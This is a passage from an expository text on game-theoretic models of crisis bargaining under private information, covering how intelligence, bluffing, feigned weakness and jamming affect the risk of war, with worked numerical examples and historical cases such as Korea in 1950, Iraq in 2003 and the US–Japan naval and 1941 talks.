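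### What holds under any procedure

These are only a few of the procedures that two states might use, and no one can check them all. In 1990 the political scientist Jeffrey Banks found a method that avoids this problem for crises in which only one side has private information. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, by Fey and Ramsay, extended his approach to crises in which both sides do.

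The method uses a theorem called the revelation principle. In theory, any negotiating procedure, however complicated, can be replaced by a machine to which each state reports its type and which then delivers the result those types would have reached. No state can gain by lying to the machine, because it could then have gained in the original talks by behaving as the other type would, and would already have done so. Fey and Ramsay add that agreements must be voluntary, so the machine can never hold a state to terms that are worse for it than war. Anything that is impossible for such a machine is impossible in every negotiation.

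These two conditions limit what A can get in the running example. Suppose that some procedure always ends in peace. A resolute B must get at least 0.45, because it could fight instead. An irresolute B can act as a resolute one would and get the same terms. Both types therefore get at least 0.45, which leaves A with at most 0.55, the same as the safe demand. If A's reports are sometimes wrong, so that A can never rule out a resolute B, no procedure can give A more than 0.55 without some risk of war.

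The same reasoning shows how much war risk A must accept to do better. An irresolute B will accept less than 0.45 only if pretending to be resolute is dangerous. For every 10 percentage points of war risk that a resolute B faces, A can take another 0.03 from an irresolute B but loses 0.015 if B is resolute. After a report of "irresolute" with a precision of 80%, A's belief that B is resolute is 43%, so each 10-point increase raises A's expected payoff by about 0.011 and the overall risk of war by about 4.3 points. If B knows what A has learned, no procedure can give A an extra 0.01 without adding at least 4 points to the overall risk of war.

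The tough demand is at the far end of this scale because it makes war with a resolute B certain. It raises A's payoff to 0.66 and the risk of war to 43%. A's gain grows in proportion to the risk, so if A could design the negotiations, it would make the tough demand whenever it believed the probability that B is resolute was below two thirds, and the safe demand if the probability was higher. More rounds, lotteries or mediators would not help A. Leventoğlu reaches the same conclusion in general. If one side can set the procedure and is unsure of the other's cost of war, the only prediction is Fearon's tradeoff, in which a larger share comes with a larger risk of war.

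Fey and Ramsay prove that when there is uncertainty over the costs of war, a state is at least as likely to fight, and does at least as well on average, if it is more resolute, whatever the bargaining procedure. They also prove that some procedure always avoids war, such as dividing the prize according to the odds of victory, which means an even split in the running example. Under any procedure, greater resolve can get a state a better result only if there is some chance of war.

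The last of these limits how much intelligence about resolve can help A. Under rules that guarantee peace, B gets the same average settlement whether or not it is resolute, so A gains nothing from knowing which it is. If each side's cost of war can be as low as zero, each side's average share must equal its chance of winning. A state with no cost of war will accept no less than that, and the two chances add up to the whole prize.

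### Why strength is harder

If A is unsure of B's strength, there may be no bargaining procedure that rules out war. Fey and Ramsay give the 1973 Arab–Israeli war as an example of this kind of uncertainty. Few people doubted that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the costs of war are low enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. When the costs exceed a critical amount, some procedure avoids it.

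In Reed's model, where only B knows the odds, the critical amount is the gap between A's average chance of winning and its lowest possible chance. In the earlier example, A's chance was equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%, so the average was 50% and the gap was 0.3. The two sides' combined costs were also 0.3, just enough for a fixed settlement to avoid war. A settlement of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B gives A as much as it expects from war on average, and even the strongest B as much as it would get by fighting. When A made a take-it-or-leave-it demand instead, the risk of war was 50%.

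Intelligence can break this settlement. Suppose both sides see news about the odds. The chance that the news is good for A rises linearly from 0 if A's true chance of winning is 20% to 1 if it is 80%. Good news raises A's average chance of winning to 60%, so A now expects 0.5 from war and refuses 0.4. If the rule allows no other division, half of all crises end in war, up from none. No other rule can guarantee peace after good news, because the strongest B that A might still face would need at least 0.6, and 0.5 and 0.6 add up to more than the whole province.

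The theorem shows only that peace cannot be guaranteed. The unavoidable risk of war might be small, since a very strong B is rare after good news. Fey and Ramsay also suggest that an outside power could pay towards the settlement, and here it would have to add a tenth of the province's value. A rigid compromise that makes reports about resolve harmless can make reports about strength dangerous, because a state that learns it is stronger has less to fear from war.

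### More than one demand

Fey extends the game in which A is unsure of its chance of winning by letting A make a second demand. B can accept the first demand or wait for the second, which is final. In equilibrium, every type of B refuses the first demand and A then makes the demand it would have made in the one-demand game, so the risk of war is the same.

This happens because A inevitably draws conclusions from a refusal. If weak rivals accepted the first demand, A would infer that those who refused were strong and ask them for less, so weak rivals would do better to refuse too. The game about resolve works the same way. If every irresolute B accepted a first demand of 0.7, A would follow a refusal with the safe demand of 0.55, so an irresolute B would refuse and wait for the lower demand.

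Fey finds the same when A gets news between the two demands. B could accept the first demand to stop A from learning more, but it never does. News has an even chance of making war more likely over the same ranges of cost as before. The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that neither side loses anything by waiting and that B never makes an offer of its own. If waiting led to losses, some weak rivals would probably settle early.

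The right to make a counteroffer matters more. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar 2008) starts from a model by Powell in which two states take turns making offers. One state would rather fight than live with the status quo, and the other tries to buy it off without knowing the dissatisfied state's cost of war. In Powell's model, an offer that is too small still leads straight to war, even though the dissatisfied state could have made a counteroffer.

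Leventoğlu and Tarar trace this to timing. Each state can go to war only in a round when the other makes the offer. When the dissatisfied state proposes, its rival can hold out for a very good deal, knowing that the dissatisfied state can't attack until the next round. The dissatisfied state gains nothing from proposing, so it fights instead. If states can go to war in any round, both have some leverage, and there is also an equilibrium with no risk of war, in which a state that gets too small an offer makes a counteroffer that its rival accepts.

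The peaceful equilibria exist only if the dissatisfied state is patient enough. A leader who expects to lose office soon may be too impatient, as may a state whose rival is mobilising or finding allies. Slow communications have a similar effect. If the state is patient, a misleading report that leads its rival to make a low first offer may delay a settlement rather than cause a war. Leventoğlu and Tarar think this fits crises such as the one over Morocco in 1911. Germany first demanded the whole of the French Congo, then settled for considerably less without fighting.

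But no matter how patient the states are, there are still equilibria in which a low offer leads to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar consider the peaceful equilibria more plausible where both kinds exist, but the model alone does not determine which kind two governments will reach. Fey and Ramsay point out that in the peaceful equilibria, resolute and irresolute states behave alike and get the same payoff. The uninformed state therefore gives up any chance to profit from what it knows about its rival.

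### Rivals that reveal themselves

In the running example, a resolute B can't correct a false report by protesting, because an irresolute B would protest too. If an irresolute B were honest, A would leave it with no more than it would get by fighting. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that this changes when the two sides share what they save by avoiding war. Overclaiming must also be risky, in that the other side is less likely to grant a larger demand even when it believes the threat behind it.

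In Trager's model, one state says how much it needs to stay at peace, the other chooses a small, medium or large concession, and the first then decides whether to fight. Suppose the first state, B, is irresolute and values the three concessions at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. B thinks there is a 20% chance that the other state, A, would make the large concession to avoid war, and a 50% chance that A would go as far as the medium one but no further.

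If B asks for the medium concession, it has a 70% chance of getting it and otherwise gets the small one, for an average of 0.51. If it asks for the large one, it has only a 20% chance of getting it and otherwise gets the small one, because an A that refuses believes that B would fight even if offered the medium one. Asking for the large concession therefore averages 0.42, so a B that would settle for less admits it, and A can believe a B that insists on the large one. But if A had a 60% chance of making the large concession and a 30% chance of stopping at the medium one, B would average 0.66 by exaggerating and 0.57 by being honest. A would then learn little from what B says.

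Trager sees this mechanism in the last days before the ground war of 1991. Iraq had offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which would have forced Iraqi troops to abandon their equipment. The United States was giving up a slower withdrawal that Iraq was much more likely to carry out, so Iraqi leaders could infer that Washington was willing to fight for the shorter timetable.

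In this model, talk never raises the risk of war as long as the speaker is unlikely to be the least resolute type. Talk gives states information that does not depend on spies and lets a resolute state contradict a spy's mistaken report. Some wars still happen because Trager allows for pairs of states that no compromise would satisfy.

Better knowledge of a state's weakness can undermine this kind of diplomatic communication. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) studies a state that may demand concessions from a target on two separate issues. If the state asks for only one concession, it passes up the chance of getting both, so the target takes the demand seriously. In one example, the target initially sees a 36% chance that the other state would fight unless it got both concessions. After a demand for both, that estimate rises to 69%.

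Trager then varies how likely the target is to give way on the first issue. As that probability rises from 10% to 70%, the risk of war falls from 73% to 43%. If the probability rises further, the risk jumps from below 40% to above 60%. At that point, the target looks so likely to yield on the first issue that even states that would never fight over it demand it. A target that hears a demand for both issues can then no longer tell whether the first matters to the state making the demand.

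A well-publicised report that the target was weak on one issue could cause this jump. The demands grow for the same reason as in the game between A and B, but they also become less informative, which does further harm. Even after the jump, the risk is below the 71% that the two sides would face if they could not communicate.

### Pressure short of war

B may also be able to respond to a demand without accepting it or going to war. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add measures such as sanctions, cyberattacks and limited air strikes, which they call hassling. In their model, a challenger does something that harms a defender, and the defender can accept it, hassle the challenger or go to war. Only the defender knows its war payoff, and whatever improves that payoff may also make hassling easier or harder.

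Their leading case is Israel's destruction of a Syrian nuclear reactor. Israeli leaders saw a nuclear-armed Syria as a threat to their country's existence, and Israel had a secret way to disable Syria's air defences. The older models would predict that a state this willing and well equipped would go to war. Israel instead used the capability for a single air strike, which made a larger war unnecessary.

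Kenkel and Schram use Fey and Ramsay's method, so their results hold under any bargaining procedure. If a defender's hidden advantages help it more with hassling than with war, defenders with higher war payoffs are less likely to fight. If those advantages make it worse at hassling, a defender with a higher war payoff can end up worse off. An intelligence service could therefore correctly report how ready a rival was for war and still mislead its government about whether the rival would start one.

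In one of their examples, the less capable defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from hassling, so it fights. The more capable one gets 0.2 from war and 0.3 from hassling, so it hassles. Their challenger gains by acting against either. Suppose instead that it lost 0.1 in a war, gained 0.3 if the defender only hassled it, and got nothing if it held back. It would then act only if it believed the defender was more than 25% likely to be the more capable kind.

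If the challenger initially puts the chance that the defender is more capable at 20%, it holds back and there is no war. Suppose it then gets intelligence reports that are right 70% of the time. In 100 crises, the intelligence service reports a more capable defender 38 times and is right in 14 of them. After each of these 38 reports, the challenger raises its estimate to 37% and acts, and the 24 defenders wrongly reported as more capable go to war. The intelligence emboldens the challenger by making its rival look stronger, and the challenger makes no demand.

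### What the argument needs

The tougher demand therefore does not depend on there being only one round, or on A holding all the bargaining power. If a coin toss decides who makes the demand, the danger is halved but not removed. Nor does the prize have to be divisible, as long as there is a choice between a course that every rival would tolerate and a more profitable one that some would fight. In the contests of endurance described earlier, by contrast, neither side could ask for more, and better knowledge of one's own stakes made disaster less likely. The argument also requires that the rival cannot easily prove a report wrong, so it is weakest where patient governments trade offers and both expect to gain from a settlement.

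An even split would satisfy every type of B, but A must also agree to it, and intelligence can affect whether A does. Suppose A can refuse arbitration and issue an ultimatum, at a diplomatic penalty of 0.1. If A is 75% sure that B is resolute and has no reports, the ultimatum is worth 0.55, or 0.45 after the penalty, so A prefers the arbitrator's 0.5. A report of "irresolute" with a precision of 80% raises the ultimatum's value to 0.66, or 0.56 after the penalty. A then refuses arbitration, and 15 crises in 100 end in war.

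## What changes when the rival knows it is being read

In the game with a single demand, A's reports have the same effect whether or not B knows that A has spies, because B only compares what it would get by accepting the demand with what it expects from war.

A resolute B would not even accept a loss to correct a false report by displaying its resolve. It gets 0.45 from the safe demand and 0.45 from fighting, so only A would gain from the correction.

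B's knowledge that it is being read matters when B can act before A makes its demand, for example by hiding its troops, jamming A's satellites or letting in inspectors. It also matters when there are further rounds of bargaining, because B may hold out in the hope that A is bluffing. Finally, it matters when A has to decide whether to carry out a threat, because B can use what A knows to judge whether the threat is credible.

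### Not knowing what the other side knows

Chadefaux (2018), in *What the Enemy Knows*, studies a state, A, that knows its own strength but not whether its opponent, B, knows it too. A is either weak or strong. B receives a signal about A's strength. The signal may be conclusive, worthless or anything in between, and A does not know which. A then makes a demand, which B accepts or rejects.

Suppose A would win a war 40% of the time if it is weak and 80% of the time if it is strong, and that war costs each side 0.1. Everyone knows there is an 80% chance that A is strong. There is a 25% chance that B has found out whether A is weak or strong. If B has not found out, it puts A's average chance of winning at 72% and accepts any demand up to 0.82, so a strong A can safely ask for that much.

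A weak A can demand 0.5, which B will accept even if it knows that A is weak, or it can demand 0.82, as a strong A would. The higher demand gets it 0.82 if B doesn't know that A is weak and a war worth 0.3 if B does, for an average of 0.69. So a weak A bluffs, and war breaks out whenever it meets an informed B, which happens 5% of the time.

A knows the military balance exactly and is uncertain only about what B knows. If A were sure of that too, there would be no war, since an ignorant B would accept 0.82 and a weak A would ask an informed B for 0.5. A small chance that B has good intelligence therefore makes war more likely than no chance at all.

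Chadefaux proves that B changes nothing by telling A that it knows, because a B that didn't know would make the same claim to get the smaller demand.

More rounds of bargaining may not help either. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is gullible and thinks A is strong, is undecided, or is sceptical and almost sure that A is weak. A weak A can start with a large demand that a gullible B accepts, then ask for less if B refuses. Peace is guaranteed only if a sceptical B would accept the last demand. But if B is unlikely to be sceptical, A does better with a larger last demand that an undecided B accepts, even though a sceptical B would refuse it and fight.

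With unlimited rounds, A could work its way down to the sceptics, but they might not wait. In Chadefaux's example, a weak A again wins 40% of the time, war costs each side 0.1, and a deal loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. If B is sure A is weak, it expects 0.5 from fighting now and at most 0.7 from a later deal, before the loss from delay. It would wait about three rounds at most, so four kinds of B may be enough to make war possible.

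Uncertainty about the other side's knowledge can also delay a settlement. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, analyse a seller who makes repeated offers to a buyer. If the buyer knows the seller is unsure what the good is worth to the buyer, and the seller can make new offers quickly, they trade almost at once. The buyer can count on the price falling soon, so the seller gains nothing by holding out. But trade can be delayed for a long time if the buyer thinks the seller may know for certain that the buyer would pay a high price. An informed seller holds out for that price, an uninformed seller sometimes imitates it, and the buyer sometimes waits to find out which one it faces.

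Their argument can be restated for A and B. A deal with an irresolute B can give A up to 0.45 more than war, and a deal with a resolute B up to 0.15 more. Suppose B is irresolute and thinks there is an even chance that A knows this. If the two always settled at once, any A that insisted on the full 0.45 would get it, whether or not it was informed. But B could refuse briefly, and an uninformed A would soon settle for 0.15. B could therefore expect to keep at least half of the 0.30 difference, or 0.15. Together these amounts come to 0.60, but there is only 0.45 to divide, so the two sides cannot always settle at once.

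Feinberg and Skrzypacz find that the delay disappears if even the best-informed seller has a little doubt. A source could therefore cause delay only if it were never wrong, and being right 99% of the time would not be enough. In their game delay only wastes time, but in a crisis it also gives armies time to mobilise.

### Looking weak on purpose

By late September 1950 the North Korean army could no longer put up organised resistance, and the American government had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel or go on and unify Korea. It was unsure only about China. As Slantchev (2010) recounts in *Feigning Weakness*, American officials looked for the preparations China would need to make for a serious war and did not find them. China had not sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had also missed what seemed the best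 moment to attack, just after the American landing at Inchon. Its warnings came through state media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans were known to distrust.

In late November the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had actually moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They had marched along mountain roads and hidden during the day, and officers could shoot any man who moved while aircraft were overhead. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive that was supposed to get the troops "home by Christmas", but a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

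Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain. If China wanted to keep American troops away from its border, entering openly and early might have stopped them without a fight. Slantchev answers that a state wants its rival to think it strong during bargaining but weak if war breaks out. An open deployment would have exposed Chinese troops to American air power and might have led the United States to commit more forces.

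In Slantchev's model, a state that knows its own strength makes a demand, and its opponent accepts or fights. Before fighting, the opponent can mobilise extra forces, which is worth the expense only against a strong enemy.

| The demanding state is | Its chance of winning against an unprepared opponent | Its chance of winning against a prepared opponent |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 10% | 6% |
| strong | 90% | 70% |

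War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and mobilising the extra forces lowers the opponent's by another 0.1. The opponent initially thinks there is an even chance that the state is strong. In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands 0.5. A strong state demands 0.9 in 40% of cases and feigns weakness in the other 60% by demanding 0.5. The opponent rejects the larger demand five-sixths of the time and mobilises before fighting. It rejects the smaller demand half the time and goes to war unprepared.

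The strong state averages 0.65 whether it demands 0.9 or 0.5. If it demands 0.9, it has a one-in-six chance of getting it and otherwise fights a war worth 0.6. If it demands 0.5, it has an even chance of getting it and otherwise fights a surprise war worth 0.8.

Of 100 such states, all 50 weak ones and 30 of the strong ones demand 0.5. An opponent that hears this smaller demand should therefore still see a 37.5% chance that it faces a strong state, and should not take the absence of a threatening gesture as proof of weakness. In 15 crises out of 100, the opponent ends up unprepared in a fight with a strong enemy.

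Slantchev's formula implies that feints are more common when the opponent already expects weakness. If the opponent initially thought there was a 70% chance that the state was strong, a strong state would feign weakness only about 26% of the time. Feints also become rarer as the value of surprise rises, because the opponent mobilises as a precaution on weaker evidence.

The model is only one possible explanation of China's behaviour. As Slantchev notes, some scholars think the Chinese threat was credible and American officials wrongly dismissed it, while others think China wanted to fight. If China wanted war, its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects both views, and the model applies only if China would have preferred American troops to stop.

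A similar motive can arise in the game between A and B. Suppose A prepares less for war if it thinks B is irresolute, and that this raises B's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Refusing the tough demand is then worth 0.50 to a resolute B, compared with the 0.45 it gets from the safe demand. A resolute B now wants A's spies to report that it is irresolute, just as an irresolute B already wanted to pass for resolute.

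Suppose A is 75% sure that B is resolute, and A's intelligence service has a precision of 80%. In 100 such crises, the service would correctly identify 60 of the 75 resolute rivals. Now suppose half of those 60 hide their preparations, so the service reports them as irresolute.

| Case | Resolute rivals reported as irresolute | Irresolute rivals reported as irresolute | A's belief that B is resolute after "irresolute" | Wars per 100 crises |
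|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival hides | 15 | 20 | 43% | 15 |
| Rivals hide and A does not suspect it | 45 | 20 | 43% (should be 69%) | 45 |
| Rivals hide and A allows for it | 45 | 20 | 69% | 0 |

If A does not suspect that a resolute B is hiding its resolve, hiding triples the number of wars. If A knows how often resolute rivals hide, it stops acting on reports of "irresolute" and makes the safe demand. But then a resolute B gains nothing by hiding and may stop, which makes the reports worth acting on again. For the same reason, the strong state in Slantchev's example feigns weakness only some of the time.

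### Choosing not to look

A state may also gain when its rival knows that the state is poorly informed. Lindsey's model, described earlier, has an attacker that may turn down free information about a war. There are four possible situations, which differ in who is stronger and whether the war would be short or long. Either side would rather lose a short war than fight a long one.

| Situation | Would the attacker rather fight than accept the status quo? | Would the defender rather fight than concede? |
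|---|---|---|
| Short war, attacker stronger | yes | no |
| Short war, defender stronger | no | yes |
| Long war, attacker stronger | no | no |
| Long war, defender stronger | no | no |

The defender knows which situation the two sides are in. It also sees the attacker's first report and whether the attacker then learns the truth. An attacker that meets resistance can still back down.

An attacker that learns the truth never has to fight, because the defender concedes in the first situation and safely resists in the other three.

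Suppose instead that the first report is encouraging. The attacker now thinks there is a 60% chance that it is stronger and the war will be short, a 10% chance that the defender is stronger and the war will be short, and a 30% chance that the war will be long. A concession is worth 1 to the attacker, winning a short war is worth 0.5, and losing one is worth −0.5. For the defender, keeping what it has is worth 1, conceding is worth 0, and losing a short war is worth −1.

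If the attacker learns the truth, it gets a concession in 60 crises out of 100. If it stays ignorant, it gets one in 80, because the defender has to consider that the attacker might fight. The defender resists in the 10 crises in which it is stronger and the war would be short. If it resisted only in those, the attacker would always back down when resisted, so the defender would start resisting in every crisis. It therefore also resists in 10 of the 60 crises in which it would lose a short war. It concedes in the rest, including all 30 in which the war would be long and an informed attacker would have been bluffing.

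When the defender resists, the attacker fights half the time, which leads to 10 wars. On average the attacker neither gains nor loses from these wars, so being uninformed is worth 0.8 to it and being informed only 0.6.

After a discouraging first report, the attacker would back down if the defender resisted. The defender knows this and resists every time, so the attacker gets nothing by staying ignorant. It does better to learn the truth, because it might find that it is stronger and can win quickly. So the attacker stops looking only after good news, when more information would prevent a war.

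In the North Korean crisis of 1994, American officials took North Korea's threats seriously because they thought its leaders might not know they would lose a war. The reactors that Washington promised in return for a nuclear freeze were worth about a fifth of North Korea's annual economic output, although Washington expected South Korea and Japan to pay for much of them.

Lindsey's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. On this account, the Bush administration had concluded by September 2002 that war was better than leaving Saddam Hussein in power. It still hoped that the threat of invasion would drive Saddam into exile or provoke a coup, and new information might have weakened that threat.

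The Bush administration was more eager to re-examine assessments that made war look harder than those that supported it. When an old war plan called for up to 500,000 troops, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, asked for a new one. But the administration never asked for an update of a 2000 assessment that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction, and it was Senate Democrats who requested the well-known October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. None of the seven objectives in the CIA's $200 million collection plan for Iraq mentioned these weapons or conditions after the war. American officials told senators they had identified 550 suspect sites but gave United Nations inspectors information on only 67. On 7 March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, said the inspections needed months, and ten days later Bush issued his final ultimatum.

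There is also evidence that the administration hoped to avoid fighting. In February 2003 Bush told the Spanish prime minister there was a 15% chance that Saddam would be dead or gone by late March, and called a victory without war "the perfect solution". Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the British ambassador that the best outcome would be for pressure to force Saddam out. Lindsey argues that a government set on war would not have cared whether its threats were credible, and might have preferred Iraq to doubt them.

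This is the strongest evidence for the theory, but it isn't conclusive. Credible threats could also have won over allies and voters, and a government that had already made up its mind might have avoided unwelcome evidence for no strategic reason. A 15% chance of success is also a modest reason to remain ignorant. Lindsey acknowledges that wishful thinking played some part and that the evidence about Iraq's side is mixed. A former Iraqi deputy prime minister said Saddam was very confident that the Americans would not attack, while Saddam claimed to have known four months earlier that war was inevitable. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) goes further and finds that bargaining theory directs attention to real problems of information and commitment but doesn't adequately explain the Iraq War.

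The argument depends on the defender knowing what the attacker has learned. Lindsey defends this assumption by citing estimates that 80–90% of the material in finished intelligence comes from open collection, but concedes that the remaining 10–20% may matter most in a crisis. A better argument for it is that secrets leak. In Washington, a report that undermined the case for war would probably have reached the newspapers. And a secret search could hardly have settled whether Iraq had the weapons, since even members of Saddam's inner circle were unsure.

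North Korea fits the assumption less well. American officials could not see what its leaders knew, and leaders who had secretly learned that they would lose had every reason to hide it. Lindsey shows that the results hold as long as the chance of secret learning is low enough. In the numerical example, if a long war is worth −2 to the defender even when it wins, the limit is one in six. Above that limit, the defender does better to resist in the long-war situations too, and an attacker can no longer gain by seeming ignorant.

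### Secret precision and jamming

Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, study a case in which the rival knows it is being watched but not how accurate the other side's intelligence is. They extend a model by Jelnov and colleagues in which a weaker state suspected of building a nuclear bomb can let in inspectors or risk an attack.

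Biran and colleagues change two things. First, only the strong state knows how precise its intelligence is, though both states know the range of possible precision. Second, a weaker state that builds a bomb can try to jam the strong state's intelligence. When jamming works, the report is no better than a coin toss, and both states know how often it works.

They find that a better jammer lowers the weaker state's own payoff. Suppose the weaker state gets 1 if it builds a bomb and isn't attacked, and 0 if it builds one and is attacked. If it stays innocent, it gets 0.6 without an attack and 0.2 with one. It expects the strong state's intelligence to have a precision of 60%.

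If the strong state attacks whenever its report indicates a bomb, building is worth 0.40 to the weaker state, because the report misses the bomb 40% of the time. Staying innocent is worth 0.44, so the weaker state rarely builds. The strong state can be cautious, and it ignores a report of a bomb if it knows its intelligence is poor.

If the weaker state has a jammer that works half the time, the precision of reports about a real bomb falls to 55%. Building is then worth 0.45, which is more than staying innocent is worth. The strong state has to expect more bombs, and it attacks after every report of one. If the strong state's intelligence is poor enough, it attacks even after a report that there is no bomb. The weaker state would be better off if it could prove that it would never use the jammer.

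Better jamming has a mixed effect on war. States that refuse inspection face more attacks, but more states let inspectors in and avoid an attack.

Jamming has different effects when it is secret. In *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2020) suppose that the stronger side doesn't know whether its target can disrupt its intelligence. In their model, this ability always harms the stronger side, and it helps the target only if the stronger side thinks the target is unlikely to have it. Similarly, in the example with A and B, hiding worked only while A didn't take it into account.

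A strong state's intelligence can deter a weaker state only if the weaker state believes that intelligence is good. Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, report that both states gain from better intelligence when both know how precise it is. If the strong state keeps the precision secret, the weaker state does not necessarily gain.

### When disclosure calms a crisis

A state with excellent intelligence can therefore reduce the danger by showing its rival how good that intelligence is. In the model by Biran and colleagues, a weaker state that underestimates the precision of its rival's intelligence builds bombs too often and is worse off as a result. But a strong state with poor intelligence may make matters worse by admitting it, because the weaker state would then build more often and the strong state would attack on weak evidence. Both kinds of strong state would like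 to seem well informed, so the rival has little reason to believe a claim without proof. A demonstration is more convincing, but the rival may learn from it what to hide or jam.

In the example based on Chadefaux's game, B could prevent every war by proving that it knows A is weak, for instance with a captured document. A would then demand 0.5 instead of 0.82. B would get 0.5, the same as it expects from fighting, while A would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. Only A gains from the disclosure, so B has no reason to expose a valuable source unless A gives it a better deal in return.

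Disclosing an assessment of the rival's resolve has less predictable effects. If A reveals that it thinks B will back down, a resolute B that wants to avoid war can try to prove A wrong, provided it has a signal that an irresolute B could not copy. If B is counting on surprise, it will say nothing. If Washington had published its estimate of 70,000 Chinese troops in November 1950, Chinese commanders would have learned that their concealment was working.

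Disclosure is more promising when both sides want peace and one has misread the other's actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish between misperceiving what a rival did and misunderstanding what the rival perceived. Suppose one navy mistakes another's exercise for preparation to attack and mobilises. If the second navy doesn't know about the mistake, the mobilisation looks unprovoked, and the second navy may mobilise too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such conflicts between peaceful states can remain likely even when misperceptions are very rare. If the first navy had announced what it thought it saw, the second would at least have known why the first was mobilising.

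A third party can sometimes supply information that a government has chosen not to collect. Mediators rarely have access to state secrets, but Lindsey points out that they may not need it, because a wilfully ignorant state may be ignoring facts available to anyone. Such a state will want to refuse the mediator's help. In the numerical example, forcing the attacker to learn the truth would prevent all 10 wars, but the attacker would win a concession in only 60 crises instead of 80.

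## What history, statistics and experiments show

In the models, better intelligence raises the risk of war when it leads a cautious state to demand more, and lowers it when it leads a bold state to demand less. To tell which happened in a real crisis, a historian would need to know whether a government's intelligence improved, what the government demanded before and after, and how the crisis ended. A war that followed a mistaken report of weakness and a tougher demand would support the argument that intelligence can be dangerous. A settlement that followed an alarming report and a smaller demand would support the usual view that intelligence helps prevent war. If the demand did not change, the intelligence probably made little difference, however the crisis ended.

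Historians seldom have all of this evidence. Lindsey points out that after nearly a century of research they still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. A fair comparison also needs crises that ended peacefully, which usually leave thinner records. Two sets of talks between the United States and Japan are unusually well documented, because American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic cables during both and the texts later became public.

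### The naval ratio of 1921

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap dozens of battleships and keep the rest in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's naval experts wanted 10 to 7 against the United States. They estimated that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 10 to 7 the Americans would fall just short of that, and at 10 to 6 they would have about 1.7 times Japan's strength.

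The Cipher Bureau, a small American office in New York, was reading the cables between Tokyo and the Japanese delegation. Herbert Yardley, who ran it, published some of them in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). In the most important cable, dated 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and above all with America. They were to hold out for 10 to 7 and settle for 10 to 6.5 if they had to. They could accept 10 to 6 as a last resort, in return for limits on fortified bases in the Pacific. Hughes held to 10 to 6, and by mid-December Japan had accepted it. In exchange, Japan got a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific and kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap.

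Intelligence about a rival's willingness to concede is rarely this good. The cable listed Japan's acceptable terms in order of preference, and Japan did not know that anyone else was reading it. But Tokyo sent it 16 days after Hughes had demanded 10 to 6, so it cannot have prompted that demand. At most, it stopped him from offering 10 to 6.5.

Historians disagree about whether it did even that. Yardley thought the American side could hardly lose once it knew Japan's bargaining position, and many histories of codebreaking repeat the claim. But Hughes had publicly announced the ratio and defended it as reflecting the existing fleets, so backing away would have been awkward even without the cable. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) stresses the judgement of Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation. Katō believed Japan could not afford a war with the United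 States, and overruled the delegation's chief naval adviser, who was holding out for 70%.

The cable made a difference only if Hughes would otherwise have compromised. In that case it emboldened the American side, and the tougher demand succeeded because the intelligence was right. Either way, the case is weak evidence about the risk of war, because a failed conference would probably have led to a more expensive naval race rather than war. The bargain was also more complicated than the division of one province. Hughes got the ratio, but without stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines the American fleet would have struggled to use its advantage near Japan.

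The London naval conference of 1930 allows a rough comparison. The year before, the new secretary of state, Henry Stimson, had withdrawn the State Department's money from the Cipher Bureau, and it closed. In London, the naval powers negotiated limits on cruisers and other smaller warships, and Japan again asked for 70%. The Americans kept a ratio of about 60% for heavy cruisers on paper, but agreed to build slowly enough that Japan would have about 70% in practice for the next few years. Japan's overall ratio for the smaller ships was just under 70%.

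So the Americans settled for less without the cables than with them, as one would expect if the cables had made Hughes bargain harder. But the two conferences had different negotiators and covered different ships, and many Japanese officers resented the first treaty and were determined not to give way again. Both conferences ended in agreement.

### Reading Japan's cables in 1941

By the autumn of 1940 American army codebreakers could read the machine cipher that Japan used for its most secret diplomatic messages. Officials called the decoded cables Magic. Through most of 1941 the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, held talks with Japan's ambassador, Nomura Kichisaburō, about Japan's war in China and its advance into South-East Asia. In July Japan sent troops into southern Indochina, as the cables had led Washington to expect. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States,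 which soon cut off Japan's supply of American oil.

In November American officials learned from the cables that Tokyo was sending its last terms and had set a deadline of 25 November, which it later moved to 29 November. Tokyo told its ambassadors that after that date things were "automatically going to happen". The Americans therefore had a strong and broadly correct indication that Japan was ready to fight.

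In the models, a government that gets such a report asks for less, and for a few days Washington moved toward doing the same. State Department officials drafted a three-month truce under which Japan would leave southern Indochina and receive some oil. On 26 November Hull dropped the proposal and gave the Japanese a ten-point statement that called for withdrawal from China as well as Indochina. Japan's leaders took it as an ultimatum and on 1 December decided on war.

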